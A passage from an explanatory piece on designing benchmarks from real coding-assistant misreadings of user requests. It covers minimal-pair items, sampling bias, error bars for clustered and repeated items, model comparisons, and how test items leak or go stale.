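The result is not very precise. With 200 failures and 200 successes, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish two models that both misread few requests. The builder also has to know how common misreadings are in the original traffic, which is hard to establish because some go unnoticed and will be counted as successes.

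### Pairs that reverse the correct reading

A control can show that a model understands easy requests, but it won't show whether the model used the context to interpret a hard one. To test that, the builder can write a second version of the item with a small change that makes the other reading correct.

Suppose the developer of the memes site said earlier that all its lists should work the same way. In one version of the item, the site's list of meme creators has numbered pages. In the other, the list loads more names as the visitor scrolls. Everything else is identical, including "could we paginate?" (These details are invented.)

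| What the model does | Creators on numbered pages | Creators on a scrolling list | Share of pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always builds infinite scroll | Fails | Passes | 0% |
| Always builds page controls | Passes | Fails | 0% |
| Chooses at random | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | 25% |
| Copies the existing list | Passes | Passes | 100% |

A company that finds its agent builds infinite scroll when people say "paginate" might train it to build page controls instead. The new model would pass the original item every time, just as a model that checks how the rest of the site works would. But it would fail the second version, because it has only swapped one habit for another. The benchmark's builder should therefore give credit only when a model passes both versions.

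Linguists have long used similar pairs. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) cites BLiMP, a test of English grammar built from minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one small respect. In *M-GATE*'s own test, more than 50 models judged whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical, and they tended to err by accepting ungrammatical ones. If the test had contained only grammatical sentences, this tendency would have looked like skill.

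The altered version in a pair never happened, so it loses some of the realism that was the reason for using logs. Readers also have to agree separately on what the request means in that version. "Paginate" suggests separate pages to many people, and a scrolling list of creators may not change their minds. If the builder strengthens the hint until everyone agrees ("make it scroll like the creators list"), the request is no longer ambiguous and the pair tests very little. Some incidents will therefore have no usable altered version.

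### Whose misreadings are in the set

Even a well-designed set covers only misreadings that users complained about, in logs they agreed to share. Tang and colleagues say their data overrepresents early adopters and underrepresents weaker agents, private projects and use inside organisations.

The problems in a benchmark also depend on which tools the logged sessions came from. Misread intent accounted for 28.4% of breakdowns in code editors and 24.3% in command-line sessions. Tang and colleagues attributed 17.7% of breakdowns in editors to underspecified requests, but only 11.2% on the command line. A benchmark builder should therefore report results for each kind of session separately.

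A few users can also dominate the benchmark. The 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 code repositories, or about 13 per repository. The chance of a breakdown was 0.519 if the previous session had one, compared with 0.336 otherwise. Several incidents from one developer may therefore reflect a single habit of phrasing or one confusing project. The simplest solution is to take at most one or two items from each developer.

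### How much a score varies by chance

For items that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of a score s on n independent items is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. A score of 60% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the interval is roughly 53% to 67%.

Including several items from the same user widens the interval. If each user contributes m items, and results on the same user's items have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 40 users, five items each and a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error increases from 7 points to 10, and the 200 items give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping made the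 standard error 3.05 times as large.

Many published margins of error are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the score of 60%, the margin of error would be between 11 and 17 points.

Running each item several times makes the score a little more precise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. In that example, no number of answers can cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The builder should average the repeated answers to each item before calculating the standard error.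 Counting 200 items with five answers each as 1,000 independent results would make the score look far more precise than it is.

When two models take the same test, comparing them item by item is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose they score 60% and 66% on 200 items. If the builder treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin on the difference is about 9 points. If the models' results correlate at 0.5, the item-by-item margin is about 7 points, which is still larger than the gap. Detecting a true gap of 6 points four times out of five would take roughly 500 items. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does this kind of calculation before anyone pays for the test. It also corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two of the 45 pairs formed by ten equally good models will show a statistically significant difference by chance.

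These margins reflect only the chance involved in which questions were sampled. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population, which here consists of assistants' misreadings that users complained about. A larger sample gives a more precise score for that population but doesn't make the population more like ordinary use.

### How the items age

SpecStory logs sit in public code repositories, a common source of training data, so a newer model may have seen both the request and the user's correction. This risk is particularly high for the pagination incident, because a model trained on Tang and colleagues' paper could pass the item from memory. A paired version offers some protection because its altered half was never in the logs.

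Builders sometimes try to detect and remove leaked items, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) analyses why this is unreliable. A detector can miss leaked items and flag clean ones. Suppose 60 of 200 items have leaked, and the detector misses 40% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged items leaves 112 clean items and 24 leaked ones. A model that passes 60% of clean items and 95% of leaked ones would score 70.5% on the full set and about 66% on the remaining items. Removing 64 items would therefore correct less than half of the 10.5-point error.

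Old failures also become easier as models improve. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, though they caution that the mix of tools also changed during that time. Progress on *UXBench* has been uneven. Newer models tended to give better replies, but the correlation between release date and reply quality across 16 models was 0.52 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.85).

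Replacing old items with new failures keeps the test difficult but makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose half of the requests that are hard for A are easy for its successor. The true misreading rate falls from 6.8% for A to 4.4% for the successor, or by about a third. On the old set, the successor fails about 20% of items and A fails 37%, so the improvement looks larger than it is. On a new set made from its own failures, the successor fails 29%, so the improvement looks smaller than it is. The builder should run both models on both sets and keep some items unchanged between versions.

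Keeping the items private slows leakage, but a builder who tests a model through a company's online service still has to send that company the questions. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, keep their test items private, publish a continuously updated leaderboard, and release only examples that are not in the live test. CursorBench is also private and refreshed. Outsiders have to trust each company that its items are sound. The 16 faulty physics answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were found because that benchmark is public.

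Phan and colleagues published their 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably been exposed to the public ones or adapted to them. A builder of misreading items could split them the same way, and could also publish each private batch after replacing it, if the users' consent allows. Outsiders could then check the earlier items and reference readings, but not the batch in current use.
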